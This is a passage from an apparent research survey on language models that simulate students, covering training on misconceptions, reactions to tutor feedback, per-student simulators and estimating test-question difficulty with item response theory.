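| Llama 3.1 8B, trained, no history | 58.6% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained, recent history | 60.2% | 47.9% | 11.1% |
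| Llama 3.1 8B, trained, five-part profile | 64.4% | 51.6% | 14.9% |

The trained system did best on every measure, but it reproduced the student's mistake only about 15% of the time. This is a demanding standard, because a real student might make a different mistake on another day, and nobody has measured how often students repeat the same mistake. Even so, a tutor who practised on this simulator would usually face an error the real student did not make.

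More information about the student helped GPT-5.4 only slightly. It did worse with a student's entire history than a much smaller trained model did with none. The description of the student's knowledge also had a modest effect in the trained system. In a test on part of the data, removing everything about knowledge and misconceptions from the profile lowered the share of matching mistakes from 15.0% to 13.5%.

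The profiles may have contained little information about misconceptions. The question records show only whether an answer was right, not which wrong option the student chose, so evidence of a faulty rule has to come from three short conversations, far less than the entire test that Brown and VanLehn required. In one example from Duan and colleagues, a student had got two of three questions on squares and cubes wrong. According to the profile written before training, the student had no recurring misconception, while according to the one written afterwards, the student had trouble working out general rules about square numbers. The second profile predicted the student's messages better, but nobody asked the student or a teacher whether it was true.

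### A supervisor that checks what the student may know

All these designs need a list of what the student knows, which someone has to write or extract from records. Kang and colleagues propose instead that a supervising model judge whether the simulated person could know the fact or method in each draft reply, but this proposal is still untested.

The supervisor could handle knowledge that nobody thought to list. But it would have to judge what children find hard more accurately than the models Balog and Bakken tested did. Otherwise, it would approve too much or forbid the wrong things.

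MATHVC, a simulated maths classroom from 2024, uses a narrower version of the idea. According to Yuan and colleagues, each simulated pupil has a table listing which quantities in a problem it knows or misunderstands. If a draft reply mentions a quantity missing from the table, a controller filters the reply or has the model write another. Checking a reply against a table is easier than judging what a child would know, but someone first has to make a table for every problem.

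### When the answer is right for the student but the reasoning is not

An outside controller can reliably determine which answer a simulated student gives. In the system that draws answers at random, the language model stated the answer it had been given in all 1,895 responses. For a misconception as exact as Anna's, a few lines of code could calculate 63 for 82 − 25 and the wrong answer she would give to any other subtraction.

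It is harder to ensure that the explanation fits the answer. Given the answer 63, the model might write that 8 − 2 is 6 and 5 − 2 is 3, as Anna would. It might also write that she borrowed a ten, worked out 12 − 5 = 7 and 7 − 2 = 5, and then gave 63 as her answer. Ikram and colleagues call this second kind of reply "correct-then-fudge". Both replies end in the required answer, but the second would convince a trainee teacher that Anna can borrow. The researchers who matched all 1,895 answers did not report whether the model's reasoning led to those answers.

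A controller can reduce this risk by supplying the intermediate steps as well as the answer. This is easy for column subtraction but much harder for a word problem or a computer program. A model can also check the explanation, but if the same model wrote it, as in Wu and colleagues' method, it may miss its own errors.

A controller can't calculate the answers to many of a teacher's questions in advance. If the teacher asks Anna how she worked out 63, the controller can supply the two column subtractions. But if the teacher asks why Anna thinks the method works, or whether 63 seems too big, the language model has to generate the answer a child with this belief would give. A simulated pupil could therefore make the intended mistake in every subtraction and still reply that she should have borrowed a ten.

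## Training models to make students' errors

A prompt or an outside program can restrict what a simulated student says, but it doesn't make the underlying language model any worse at the subject. Developers can also change the model itself. To make a fine-tuned simulator, they train the model further on students' answers or conversations, real or synthetic, so that it answers as students do.

Training a model to make students' errors should ease the competence paradox, because a wrong answer becomes the model's most likely reply and it no longer has to hold back the right one. But training does not automatically confine the errors to the problems that the student gets wrong. A simulated Anna who has learned to subtract the smaller digit from the larger could start adding fractions wrongly too.

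### The student data paradox

Sonkar, Liu and Baraniuk (2024) gave an early warning in *Student Data Paradox and Curious Case of Single Student-Tutor Model*. They trained two sizes of Vicuna, an openly available chat model, on 648 tutor-student conversations about college biology. The models learned to write the student's lines, including the misconceptions. The researchers then gave the models standard tests without asking them to play a student.

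| Accuracy of the larger model (%) | Before training | After training on the tutor's lines | After training on the student's lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science questions) | 57.1 | 57.3 | 46.5 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common false beliefs) | 51.5 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 56.7 | 57.0 | 57.1 |

A tutoring system needs to model how students go wrong, but training its language model on student data can make that model less reliable. Sonkar and colleagues call this the student data paradox.

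Scores on ARC and TruthfulQA fell by 11 and 17 points, while MMLU hardly changed, so the training had probably not erased much of the model's knowledge. The scoring may explain part of the difference. Researchers usually score ARC by which answer text the model assigns the highest probability, and MMLU by which answer letter it assigns the highest probability. A model that has learned to write students' false statements could score lower on ARC and still produce the right letters on MMLU.

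Training on the tutor's half of the same conversations did not cause this damage, so conversations about biology are not harmful in themselves. This does not quite prove that the misconceptions caused the loss, because students' lines also differ from tutors' in other ways, such as how confident they sound. A third model trained only on students' correct replies would have shown whether the misconceptions were responsible.

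As a remedy, the researchers placed a special marker before and after every student line in the training data, so that the model could associate the errors with a student speaking rather than with answering questions in general. The markers recovered about half of what the larger model had lost on TruthfulQA, but only a fifth of what it had lost on ARC.

Developers could avoid the problem by using separate models for the tutor and the student, but Sonkar and colleagues argue that one student model would not be enough because students contradict one another. To solve Ax = B, one student writes x = A/B and another writes x = B + A. If no model can follow both rules consistently, developers need a separate model for each compatible set of misconceptions, and there could be a great many sets. The conclusion follows if models struggle to represent contradictory rules, which the paper presents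 as a hypothesis.

If a model is used only to simulate a student, a low score on a science test matters little. It matters much more whether the model makes its errors on the problems that student would get wrong.

### One wrong rule

In their study of how models acquire misconceptions, Liu and colleagues tested this with algebra. One of their mal-rules concerns brackets. The student multiplies only the last term in the bracket by the number in front:

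| Step | Correct | With the mal-rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3(2x + 4) = 30 | 3(2x + 4) = 30 |
| Remove the bracket | 6x + 12 = 30 | 2x + 12 = 30 |
| Subtract 12 | 6x = 18 | 2x = 18 |
| Divide | x = 3 | x = 9 |

The student's only mistake is in removing the bracket. A good simulation of this student would answer 9 here but solve 5x + 2 = 17 correctly, because that equation has no bracket.

The researchers wrote a program that generates linear equations of 16 types and solves them step by step, either correctly or with one of 20 misconceptions. They first trained three models of four to eight billion parameters on correct solutions until each solved at least 90% of the equations. They then trained each model on 100 to 3,200 examples of a single misconception. A simulation counted as successful if the model reproduced the misconception on at least 90% of the problems it applied to and solved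 at least 90% of the other problems correctly.

The models could learn a misconception, but as they did, they also got worse at equations it didn't apply to. For example, a model trained on the bracket error would become less reliable on equations without brackets. Performance fell more on the types of equation the misconception applied to, but it fell substantially on the others too.

Mixing correct solutions into the training data restored much of the lost accuracy. For most misconceptions, one correct example for every four faulty ones was enough, and the Llama model needed only 200 to 400 correct examples. These examples did not weaken the misconception. The model still made the bracket error in 90% to 95% of cases.

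This is encouraging for training on real pupils' work, since a pupil's complete test already contains both correct and wrong answers. A dataset filtered to keep only the mistakes is easier to study but probably worse for training.

### Ten wrong rules together

Liu and colleagues then trained models on ten misconceptions at once. Their ability to solve problems correctly stayed stable or improved, rising from 93% to 98%, although the researchers had added no extra correct examples. With enough examples, the models also became steadily better at reproducing each misconception.

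The ten included three incompatible ways of solving Ax = B, which give x = A + B, x = A − B and x = A/B. A single model learned all of them and could still solve the equation correctly. This is fairly strong evidence against the assumption in the argument for separate student models, at least for short algebra problems.

Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing many kinds of error helps a model distinguish right from wrong reasoning. Another, more mechanical explanation is that a model trained on only one misconception can produce it every time, whatever the prompt asks for, while a model that has to produce ten different errors on request must learn to connect each error with the request for it. The markers in the biology conversations served a similar purpose.

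The models needed a lot of data to learn ten misconceptions. With 80 examples of each, they reached 90% on only one. A class of 20 to 30 pupils could not supply that many examples, especially since most misconceptions are rare. Schools would have to pool their records, or developers would have to generate examples with a program, as these researchers did.

### Why the working matters

The training examples described so far showed every step of the solution. When Liu and colleagues trained the models on only the problem and the final wrong answer, the models reproduced the misconceptions less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples. For the bracket error, the figure was below 1%.

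They conclude that a model needs the student's steps to learn where the error enters the solution. The answer 9 alone does not show that the student forgot to multiply 2x by 3, so a model could connect that answer with the wrong part of the calculation.

But the failure may have a simpler cause. Without written steps, a model has to do the whole calculation before writing anything, and small models are bad at this even when the task is to give the right answer. In equations of the form A(Bx + C) = D, the bracket error always gives the correct solution multiplied by A. In the example, A and the correct solution are both 3, so the wrong answer is 9. A model that could work out the correct solution would therefore need only one more multiplication to get the wrong one. Training some models on correct final answers alone would help separate the two explanations.

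Either way, this is a serious practical problem because most school tests record only final answers. Two research teams have tried to use language models to supply the students' missing working.

Ikram and colleagues generated several explanations for each wrong answer and wanted to keep only those that led to that answer. To check this, they had another model finish each explanation, a task in which strong models had tended to correct the mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer only 21.6% of the time, or 25.7% with five examples in the prompt. The best prompted model, gpt-oss-20b, reached it 61.7% of the time.

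The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, to continue faulty reasoning without repairing it. It reached the student's answer 70.2% of the time and the correct answer only 4.6% of the time. Training therefore did far more to stop the model from correcting the student than choosing a more capable model did. The trained model still reached a different wrong answer in the remaining 25% of cases, so the filter probably also rejects some good explanations. The student solutions in this data also came from GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than real students.

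Ross and Andreas (2025), in *Learning to Make Mistakes*, trained a model without any examples of student errors. Their method has the model check its own guesses about misconceptions.

1. The model proposes a wrong answer that a pupil might give, such as 17.
2. It infers a misconception that could lead to this answer, such as the belief that the range is the largest number.
3. Working from this misconception, it answers the question as the pupil would.
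4. If the answer is 17 again, the example receives more weight in training.

The researchers used the examples to train one model to play students and another to diagnose them. These models then generated new examples, and the researchers repeated the process for four rounds.

They tested the trained simulator on real questions from the Eedi collection, where it had to choose the wrong option that matched an expert's description of a misconception. Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 40.8% to 44.4%, a small gain. GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% without additional training, but this was still far below the 92.4% it scored when solving the problems correctly.

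The method is weak because it tests only whether the model's outputs are consistent with each other. If a model wrongly treats some mistake as common among pupils, it can still infer the misconception and reproduce the answer, so the example will pass. The check was more useful for writing wrong options. Keeping only the options that passed, with no training, raised the share of GPT-4.1's options that matched an expert's from 44.7% to 49.0%.

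### Rewarding the right reaction to feedback

A simulated student that reproduces an error may still abandon it when a teacher objects. Do and colleagues therefore trained two of the models that had changed their answers after almost any feedback. They wanted the models to correct themselves after targeted feedback, which explains the student's mistake, but not after misaligned feedback about a different mistake or a generic request to try again.

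The researchers first had GPT-4o mini write examples of the desired behaviour, with three student replies for each piece of feedback. After targeted feedback, the student accepted the correction. After the other two kinds of feedback, the student defended the answer, kept it without much comment or sounded confused. GPT-4o mini also checked the replies and rejected those that did not fit. This left about 7,100 examples for the Malrule problems and 6,000 for the Eedi questions.

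Training on these examples raised the Selective Flip Score (SFS) by the following amounts, compared with the longer of the two prompts that the researchers had tried:

| Increase in SFS | Malrule | Eedi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | +0.555 | +0.250 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.447 | +0.090 |

Qwen had started at almost zero on both collections, and Llama at about 0.14 and 0.08, so the improvement on Malrule is very large.

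This result may be less impressive than it looks, because the generic feedback was always the same sentence. A model could learn to keep its answer whenever that sentence appeared and ignore what the other feedback said. If it always corrected itself after targeted and misaligned feedback but never after generic feedback, its flip rates would be 1, 1 and 0, giving an SFS of 0.5. Both models ended up slightly above this on Malrule, so they must have learned to distinguish at least some correct diagnoses from wrong ones. On Eedi, both ended up well below 0.5, and we can't tell from the score alone whether they learned to do this. However, Do and colleagues report that training reduced flips after misaligned feedback as well as generic feedback.

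They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The reward depended on the feedback and on whether the student changed to the correct answer:

| Feedback | Changes to the correct answer | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | +1 | −1 |
| Misaligned | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Generic | −0.5 | +0.5 |

These numbers make the average reward proportional to the SFS. Let F_T, F_M and F_G again be the three flip rates. After targeted feedback, the average reward is F_T − (1 − F_T) = 2F_T − 1. After misaligned feedback, it is −½F_M + ½(1 − F_M) = ½ − F_M, and after generic feedback it is ½ − F_G. If all three kinds of feedback are equally common, then:

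average reward = ⅓[(2F_T − 1) + (½ − F_M) + (½ − F_G)]

= ⅔[F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)] = ⅔ × SFS

As with the SFS, a student who always gives in and one who never does both average zero, so the model can do better only by reacting differently to different feedback.

The training may match the SFS less closely than the formula suggests. The model wrote four replies to each piece of feedback, and the standard version of this training method divides the rewards by how much the four vary. A reward of 0.5 then has the same effect as a reward of 1. If Do and colleagues kept this step, flips after unhelpful feedback counted for about twice as much as they do in the SFS.

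Reinforcement learning raised the scores further, without increasing flips after misaligned feedback in three of the four combinations of model and collection. The exception was Llama on Eedi, which corrected itself more often after both targeted and misaligned feedback, perhaps because the misconceptions in Eedi are harder to tell apart. Models trained on one collection also improved considerably on the other, so they had not simply memorised the problems.

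All of this makes the models better at a behaviour that the researchers specified. No real pupil's reaction to feedback went into the training.

### Matching real conversations

Scarlatos and colleagues trained language models on real students' messages, using about 1,900 online conversations in which human tutors helped middle-school students with multiple-choice maths questions on the Eedi platform. They compared each message a model wrote with the one the real student had sent.

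The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model GPT-5 mini in several ways and trained two small Llama models on the conversations. They trained the Llama models further on pairs of candidate messages, favouring the message in each pair that scored better on the researchers' own measures. The table gives three of the seven measures. The researchers checked for the same error only where the real student had made one.

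| Simulator | Same kind of message | Both right or both wrong | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, simple prompt | 50.0% | 59.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4.1, student's personality described | 52.7% | 60.4% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1, similar conversation as an example | 50.9% | 59.9% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning | 57.6% | 58.7% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 66.5% | 55.6% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 66.7% | 56.7% | 6.6% |
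| Llama 3.1 8B, trained further on pairs | 68.4% | 57.6% | 5.3% |

The trained models did better on every measure except whether the student was right or wrong. They also matched the students' wording more closely. In one conversation, the tutor asked whether the student was happy to enter an answer, and the student wrote "yes". A trained model wrote "yes thank you", while GPT-5 mini wrote in a full sentence that it would enter option D.

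Most of the real students' answers were correct, and the prompted models nearly always answered correctly, so they often matched the students by default. Their small advantage on correctness therefore does not show that they were better at predicting when a student would go wrong. The advantage disappeared in a smaller comparison in which experienced maths teachers and tutors judged the messages. There, the trained 8B model matched the real student's correctness 63.8% of the time, and GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt did so 60.9% of the time.

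Even the best method reproduced the student's actual mistake only about 8% of the time. Training on preferred messages lowered this figure, probably because the candidate messages came from a model that rarely made that mistake, so there were very few good examples to prefer. The lack of written working may also have contributed, since the students' messages averaged only four words and seldom showed how a student had reached a wrong answer.

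The model fails only partly because it lacks a description of the student. In another test, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a summary of the conversation it was simulating, including information about the student's errors, and it still reproduced the right error only 18.7% of the time. Duan and colleagues later reached about 15% by training a model to use a profile of each student's earlier work.

Trained models also have stylistic problems. After the further training on pairs, the 8B model averaged 2.3 words per message, compared with 4.1 for the students and 10.9 for GPT-4.1 when given an example conversation. The trained models sounded much the same whichever student they were playing, although some real students wrote at length and others seemed helpless throughout. A trainee teacher who practised on such a simulator would keep meeting the same believable, average pupil.

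### A separate model for each student

Training a separate simulator for each student can make simulated students more individual. Few students produce enough work for this, so *StudentSim*, from Microsoft Research and the University of Illinois, used two stages of training. The first stage trained Qwen3 4B on the combined records of 100 to 200 people in a subject, so that it learned common mistakes and how to respond to guidance. The second copied the resulting model for each student and trained the copy further on that student's own records.

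This second stage used 1,000 records per player in chess, 153 per student in maths and only 73 per learner in English writing. When the researchers replaced the combined records with repeated copies of one chess player's records, the simulators predicted that player's moves less accurately and followed guidance less well.

The evaluation covered simulators of 60 people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students. One score, behavioural fidelity, measured how closely a simulator's responses matched the real student's. In chess, it was the share of positions in which the simulator chose the player's actual move. In English, it compared the number and types of errors in the simulator's essays with those in the learner's. In maths, the simulator had to pick out the student's answer from a list that also contained three answers common among other students.

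The other score, guidance responsiveness, measures how often the simulator gives the correct response after the student has made a mistake and a tutor has offered help. GPT-5.4, the main comparison, received a profile of each student in its prompt.

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
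| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Maths | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

The chess result is the most convincing evidence of individual simulation. In one position, three players chose three different moves, and their simulators reproduced all three. Maia2, a model trained to predict human moves from the position and the player's rating, predicted the same move for all three players. Across all positions, Maia2 had a fidelity of 0.454, so most of StudentSim's lead over GPT-5.4 comes from modeling how people in general play chess, and a smaller part from modeling the particular player.

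The maths result is much weaker. The students answered 70.6% of the test questions correctly, so a program that always chose the correct answer would have a fidelity of 0.706. This is higher than both StudentSim's score and GPT-5.4's, even though such a program would never make a mistake. To show that the simulators capture individual maths students, the researchers would need to report how often they choose the same wrong answer as the student on questions the student got wrong.

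### Responding to help or finding the answer

A simulator can do well on StudentSim's responsiveness score and badly on the SFS. In StudentSim's test, the guidance always concerns the problem the student got wrong and points towards the correct response, so reaching that response always counts as success. This corresponds to F_T, the first term of the SFS. The SFS also penalises correct answers that follow misaligned or generic feedback, but StudentSim's test includes no feedback of either kind.

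A model that solves every problem again as soon as a tutor speaks would therefore have excellent responsiveness. GPT-OSS 120B behaved much like this in Do and colleagues' experiment, and its SFS was close to zero.

The chess simulators were probably not doing this. A four-billion-parameter model can't easily find the best move in a difficult position by itself, and the simulators' success depended on what the tutor said. They found the right move 99.6% of the time when the tutor explained the correction directly, but 76.5% of the time when the tutor only asked leading questions. In maths, the figures were 99.1% and 87.8%. The maths problems are easier to solve without help, so it is less clear how much the simulators relied on the tutor's guidance. Researchers could find out by testing them with advice about the wrong mistake and with a bare request to try again.

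The researchers give three reasons for choosing the correct response as the target. First, educational psychologists also measure how far a learner gets with help. Second, recording each student's reaction to many different explanations would be expensive. Third, the researchers wanted to use the simulators to train a chess tutor, which requires checking whether the tutor's guidance leads to the intended move.

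But this choice also meant that the correct response always followed the guidance in the training records, whatever the real student might have done. Language models wrote the guidance for chess and maths. The simulators could therefore learn from real data how students answer at first, but not how they react to teaching. In the Eedi trial, real pupils managed 65.4% after a short hint, which is closer to GPT-5.4's responsiveness of 0.710 in maths than to StudentSim's 0.918, although the pupils and questions were different.

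## Simulated students as test-takers

Questions that look easy to an exam writer can turn out to be hard for students, so test makers try them out first. According to *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses* (2025), large tests go through repeated pilots with hundreds or thousands of participants. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) say a pilot can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A pilot also exposes the questions to people who might leak them. An adaptive test, which picks each question to suit the student's level, can't use a new question until a pilot has shown how hard it is.

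Simulated students could answer the same questions within hours. A test maker might use their answers to rank the questions by difficulty, to estimate what share of students will get each one right, or to predict which wrong option students will choose. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. Simulated students who all score far too high may still rank the questions correctly, and a simulated class whose pass rates match those of real students may still choose different wrong options.

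### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Test makers usually analyse answers with item response theory, a family of formulas that relate a student's ability to the difficulty of a question, or "item". The simplest is the Rasch model, which researchers also used to compare language models with average school students. With θ for ability and b for difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

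If the average student has θ = 0, then such a student and a very able one have these chances on two questions:

| | Easier question (b = −1) | Harder question (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average student (θ = 0) | 73% | 27% |
| Very able student (θ = 4) | 99% | 95% |

Among 300 average students, about 219 would answer the easier question correctly and 81 the harder one. Among 300 very able students, the numbers would be about 298 and 286, so the two questions would look almost equally easy.

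Statisticians measure how much information one answer gives about b as P(1 − P). This is about 0.20 for the average student on either question. For the very able student, it is 0.045 on the harder question and 0.007 on the easier one. A test maker would therefore need about four very able students to learn as much about the harder question as from one average student, and about 30 for the easier question. Answers from a language model that gets nearly everything right are similarly uninformative. Running it thousands of times helps only if its rare errors fall on the questions that students find hard.

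Fuller versions of the formula add two more numbers for each question:

P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The discrimination, a, is how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities* (2026) criticises earlier simulation work for using formulas in which a very weak student's chance of success approaches zero. A student who picks one of four options at random is right a quarter of the time.

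### Rating questions and answering them

Li and colleagues found that telling 21 models to play weak or strong students barely changed their exam scores. They also tested whether the models could identify which questions were hard, using the same 667 medical questions, 793 Cambridge English questions, and 1,338 reading and writing and 1,385 maths questions from the SAT. The difficulty of every question came from real test-takers, with more than 300 medical students answering each medical question. For the SAT, the researchers had only the labels easy, medium and hard.

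Each model saw the question and the correct answer and rated the question's difficulty. The table shows the rank correlations between these ratings and the real difficulties. The last column gives the average correlation after the researchers combined each model's ratings under different student roles.

| Model | Medical | Cambridge | SAT reading and writing | SAT maths | Average | Average, roles combined |
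|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| All 21 models | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

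As a rough guide, a model with a correlation of 0.34 puts a random pair of questions in the right order about 61% of the time, and one with a correlation of 0.44 does so about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5 was the best model at solving the problems, but it was worse at rating them than GPT-4.1 overall and much worse than Qwen2.5 32B on SAT maths.

Giving a model a single role improved its ratings in some cases and worsened them in others, but averaging ratings across roles helped nearly every model. Li and colleagues think this is because averaging cancels some of the random variation in a model's ratings, and they do not take it as evidence of successful role-play. Comparing these results with the average of several ratings made without any role would test their explanation.

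Combining different models helped less reliably. On SAT maths, the average of the 14 best models reached 0.66, or about 74% of pairs ordered correctly, but adding weaker models lowered the score. On the medical questions, adding models made the result worse from the start. The researchers seem to have picked the best models by comparing their ratings with the real difficulties, which would not be possible with entirely new questions. The models also agreed with one another more than with students, and averaging can't remove errors they share.

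The researchers then treated the 21 models as a class and calculated each question's difficulty from which models answered it correctly. These difficulties correlated with the real ones even more weakly than the ratings did, from 0.13 for the medical questions to 0.39 for SAT maths. On the medical exam, 70% of the questions in the hardest third for students were each answered correctly by over 90% of the models. This is the problem of the test-taker with θ = 4, and having only 21 models makes it worse because many questions end up with nearly the same score.

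Li and colleagues also report that the models' ratings barely predicted which questions the models themselves would get wrong, and they call this a lack of introspection. But the models were rating difficulty for students and had been shown the answers, so even good ratings need not predict the models' own errors.

### A simulated class that did better

Acquaye and colleagues had much more success with prompts. They had ten open models simulate classes of up to 300 students answering 631 multiple-choice maths questions from the US national assessment for grades 4, 8 and 12. The prompts placed 25% of the students below the basic level, 35% at basic, 25% at proficient and 15% at advanced, and described what students at each level can do.

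The correlation between simulated and real pass rates varied widely across models. With a class of 300, Gemma 2 27B reached 0.78 in grade 12, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed between 0.42 and 0.44 in all three grades. Averaging three Gemma models raised the correlations to 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for the three grades. The researchers chose those three because they had done well on the same questions, but averaging all ten models still gave correlations between 0.72 and 0.74.

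When the researchers instead asked the models what percentage of students would answer correctly, the correlations were close to zero. The questions are public, so the models may have seen them in training, but this result suggests they had not memorised the pass rates.

The simulated classes were very different from those of Li and colleagues, which may explain why the results look incompatible. Li and colleagues had one answer from each of 21 models, including some of the strongest then available. Acquaye and colleagues had hundreds of answers from each model, and most of their models made a fair number of mistakes on the questions even without a role. Their simulated students also scored higher at higher skill levels, so the roles had some effect. But all their classes had assigned skill levels, so it is unclear how much repeated answers from the same models would have achieved without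 them.

Acquaye and colleagues conclude that models with weaker maths generally simulate students better, but their own figures make this less certain. Qwen3 4B could solve 93% of the questions and had correlations of about 0.6, while Llama 3.1 8B could solve only 81% and did much worse. Model family seems to matter at least as much as mathematical ability. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) offers a more careful version of their claim: a useful simulated test-taker must know enough for its errors to depend on the question's difficulty, but not so much that it rarely makes them.

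The results also depended on the students' names, which should not matter much. In a class of 50 simulated by Gemma 2 9B, giving the students varied first names raised the grade 12 correlation from 0.67 to 0.74. When every student had the same name, the correlation ranged from 0.48 for the name Eun to 0.77 for Inaaya. The researchers do not know why names help, and they warn that the models' answers may reflect stereotypes. A test maker would have no good way to choose names for a new exam.

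The Gemma models did best on measurement questions and worse on eighth-grade algebra. In reading, Balog and Bakken's best prompt ranked questions no better than guessing, so the maths results may not carry over to other subjects.

### Giving a model an ability score

A test maker could also give the model a value of θ instead of a verbal description. Fukuhara and Domingue (2026) address this idea in *Can LLMs Interpret Psychometric Parameters?* and use the term "over-knowledge" for a simulated student that knows too much. Xu and colleagues cite the paper as raising a concern similar to competence leakage.

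Item response theory can measure how far a simulated student performs above its assigned ability. A student with ability θ = −1 should correctly answer about 27% of questions with difficulty b = 0. If a simulated student assigned that ability answers 60% correctly, its performance corresponds to an ability of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. This is 1.4 units above its assigned level, roughly the difference between a weak student and a slightly better than average one.

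Small models may ignore the assigned ability altogether. In *SMART*, Scarlatos, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) translated numerical abilities into ten verbal levels, from "minimal" to "mastery", and prompted Llama 3.2 3B to write students' answers at each level. The correlation between assigned ability and answer score was 0.02 for reading questions and −0.01 for programming tasks.

A larger model with more guidance did respond to the number, but its simulated weak students still answered too well. In *If AI struggles to simulate a struggling student*, Quesen (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the marking scheme for eighth-grade reading questions, real answers with their scores and estimated abilities, and the distribution of scores expected at the target ability. One question asked what kind of person a merchant in a story was and required a supporting detail. The simulated student at the border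 of the basic level wrote that the merchant was honest and had remembered to pay back the innkeeper after a long time, which answers both parts of the question.

Quesen also trained Qwen3 4B for the task. At ability levels where students should have shown limited skill, 70% to 100% of its answers cited evidence from the text. The study covered only five questions, one of which Quesen dropped because the model could not produce enough variation. Quesen concludes that neither method is ready for real tests and that such answers would make questions look easier than they are.

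Other researchers try to avoid the problem by changing which model answers. *One LLM Does Not Simulate All Students* (2026) measures the skills of students and language models in the same way, then assigns each student the most similar model. This produced less bias than using a single model for everyone. *PS2* (2026) replaces the prompt with a numerical control on the model's performance, which researchers can set to match a target score.

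### Training on scored answers

SMART itself, the method that Scarlatos and colleagues developed, trains a model to connect ability scores with the quality of students' answers. It is meant for questions that students answer in their own words, and works as follows:

1. Researchers fit item response theory to real students' scores, which gives an ability for each student and a difficulty for each question.
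2. They train a language model to write each student's actual answer when it receives the question and the student's ability.
3. They train it further on pairs of real answers to the same question, to favour the one whose score is more likely for a student of that ability.
4. For a new question, the model writes thousands of answers at different abilities. Another trained model scores them, and the researchers use the scores to estimate the question's difficulty.

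Suppose a weak student has a 70% chance of scoring 0 on a question and a 5% chance of scoring 2. If she wrote an answer that scored 0, the third step could pair it with another student's 2-point answer and train the model to prefer her answer for a student of that ability. The third step is needed because the model in step 2 learns to imitate the wording of answers without giving the ability score special weight.

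The researchers tested the method on reading questions for sixth-graders and on Java programming tasks from a college course. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. "Difficulty" is the correlation between predicted and real difficulty, and "ability" is the correlation between the assigned ability and the score of the simulated answer.

| Method | Difficulty, reading | Difficulty, Java | Ability, reading | Ability, Java |
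|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Trained on answers (steps 1–2) | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| SMART (steps 1–3) | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.56 |

Training on real answers clearly helped. The extra training on pairs made the simulated students follow their assigned ability much more closely, but had a mixed effect on predicted difficulty. The correlation rose for reading and fell for Java, while the rank correlation did the opposite. With only about 50 questions in each collection, differences this small could easily be due to chance, as Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge.

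A much simpler method, copying the difficulty of the most similar question in the training data, also did nearly as well on reading, with a correlation of 0.60. It failed for Java, where even averaging the difficulty of the five most similar tasks gave only 0.19, so simulation may be more useful where similar wording doesn't mean similar difficulty.

SMART's simulated students sometimes did too badly rather than too well. It overestimated the difficulty of questions that required students to summarise a passage, because even its strongest simulated students often just repeated facts from the text. The simulated answers were also not very realistic as writing, with a MAUVE score of only 0.17 for reading, though this matters little to an exam writer who needs only the answers' scores.

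The method needs a lot of human data. The reading collection contained about 85,000 answers from 63,000 students to just 49 questions, and trained human markers had scored every answer. Each training run used 60% of the questions, or roughly 50,000 answers if each question had a similar number. The Java collection was smaller, with 10,834 answers from 246 students. A large testing organisation may already have such records from earlier exams, but a school or a new testing programme would have to run the pilots it hoped to avoid.

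Ormerod (2026), in *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, extended this approach to multiple-choice questions, using 754,000 student responses to 275 questions. The average correlation with real difficulty was 0.50. Fernandez, Scarlatos, Ormerod and Lan, who had all worked on SMART, developed another training method in *CAP* (2026), short for "cross-ability preferences". It also aligns simulated students to predict how difficult questions are.

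Training may be particularly valuable for estimating discrimination, which is how well a question separates strong students from weak ones. Estimates from Ormerod's trained simulated students had a correlation of 0.45 with the real values. In *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), models without such training had to pick which of two questions had higher discrimination. Even the best was right only 46.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. The paper suggests that the models wrongly assumed harder questions separate students better, although a question that almost everyone fails separates hardly anyone.

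### From a ranking to a usable test

Ranking questions by difficulty has the best support of the three uses, but a good correlation can replace surprisingly few real students. Suppose the difficulties of new questions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A prediction with correlation r reduces the variance of what is still unknown from 1 to 1 − r². In terms of statistical information, the gain is:

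r² / (1 − r²)

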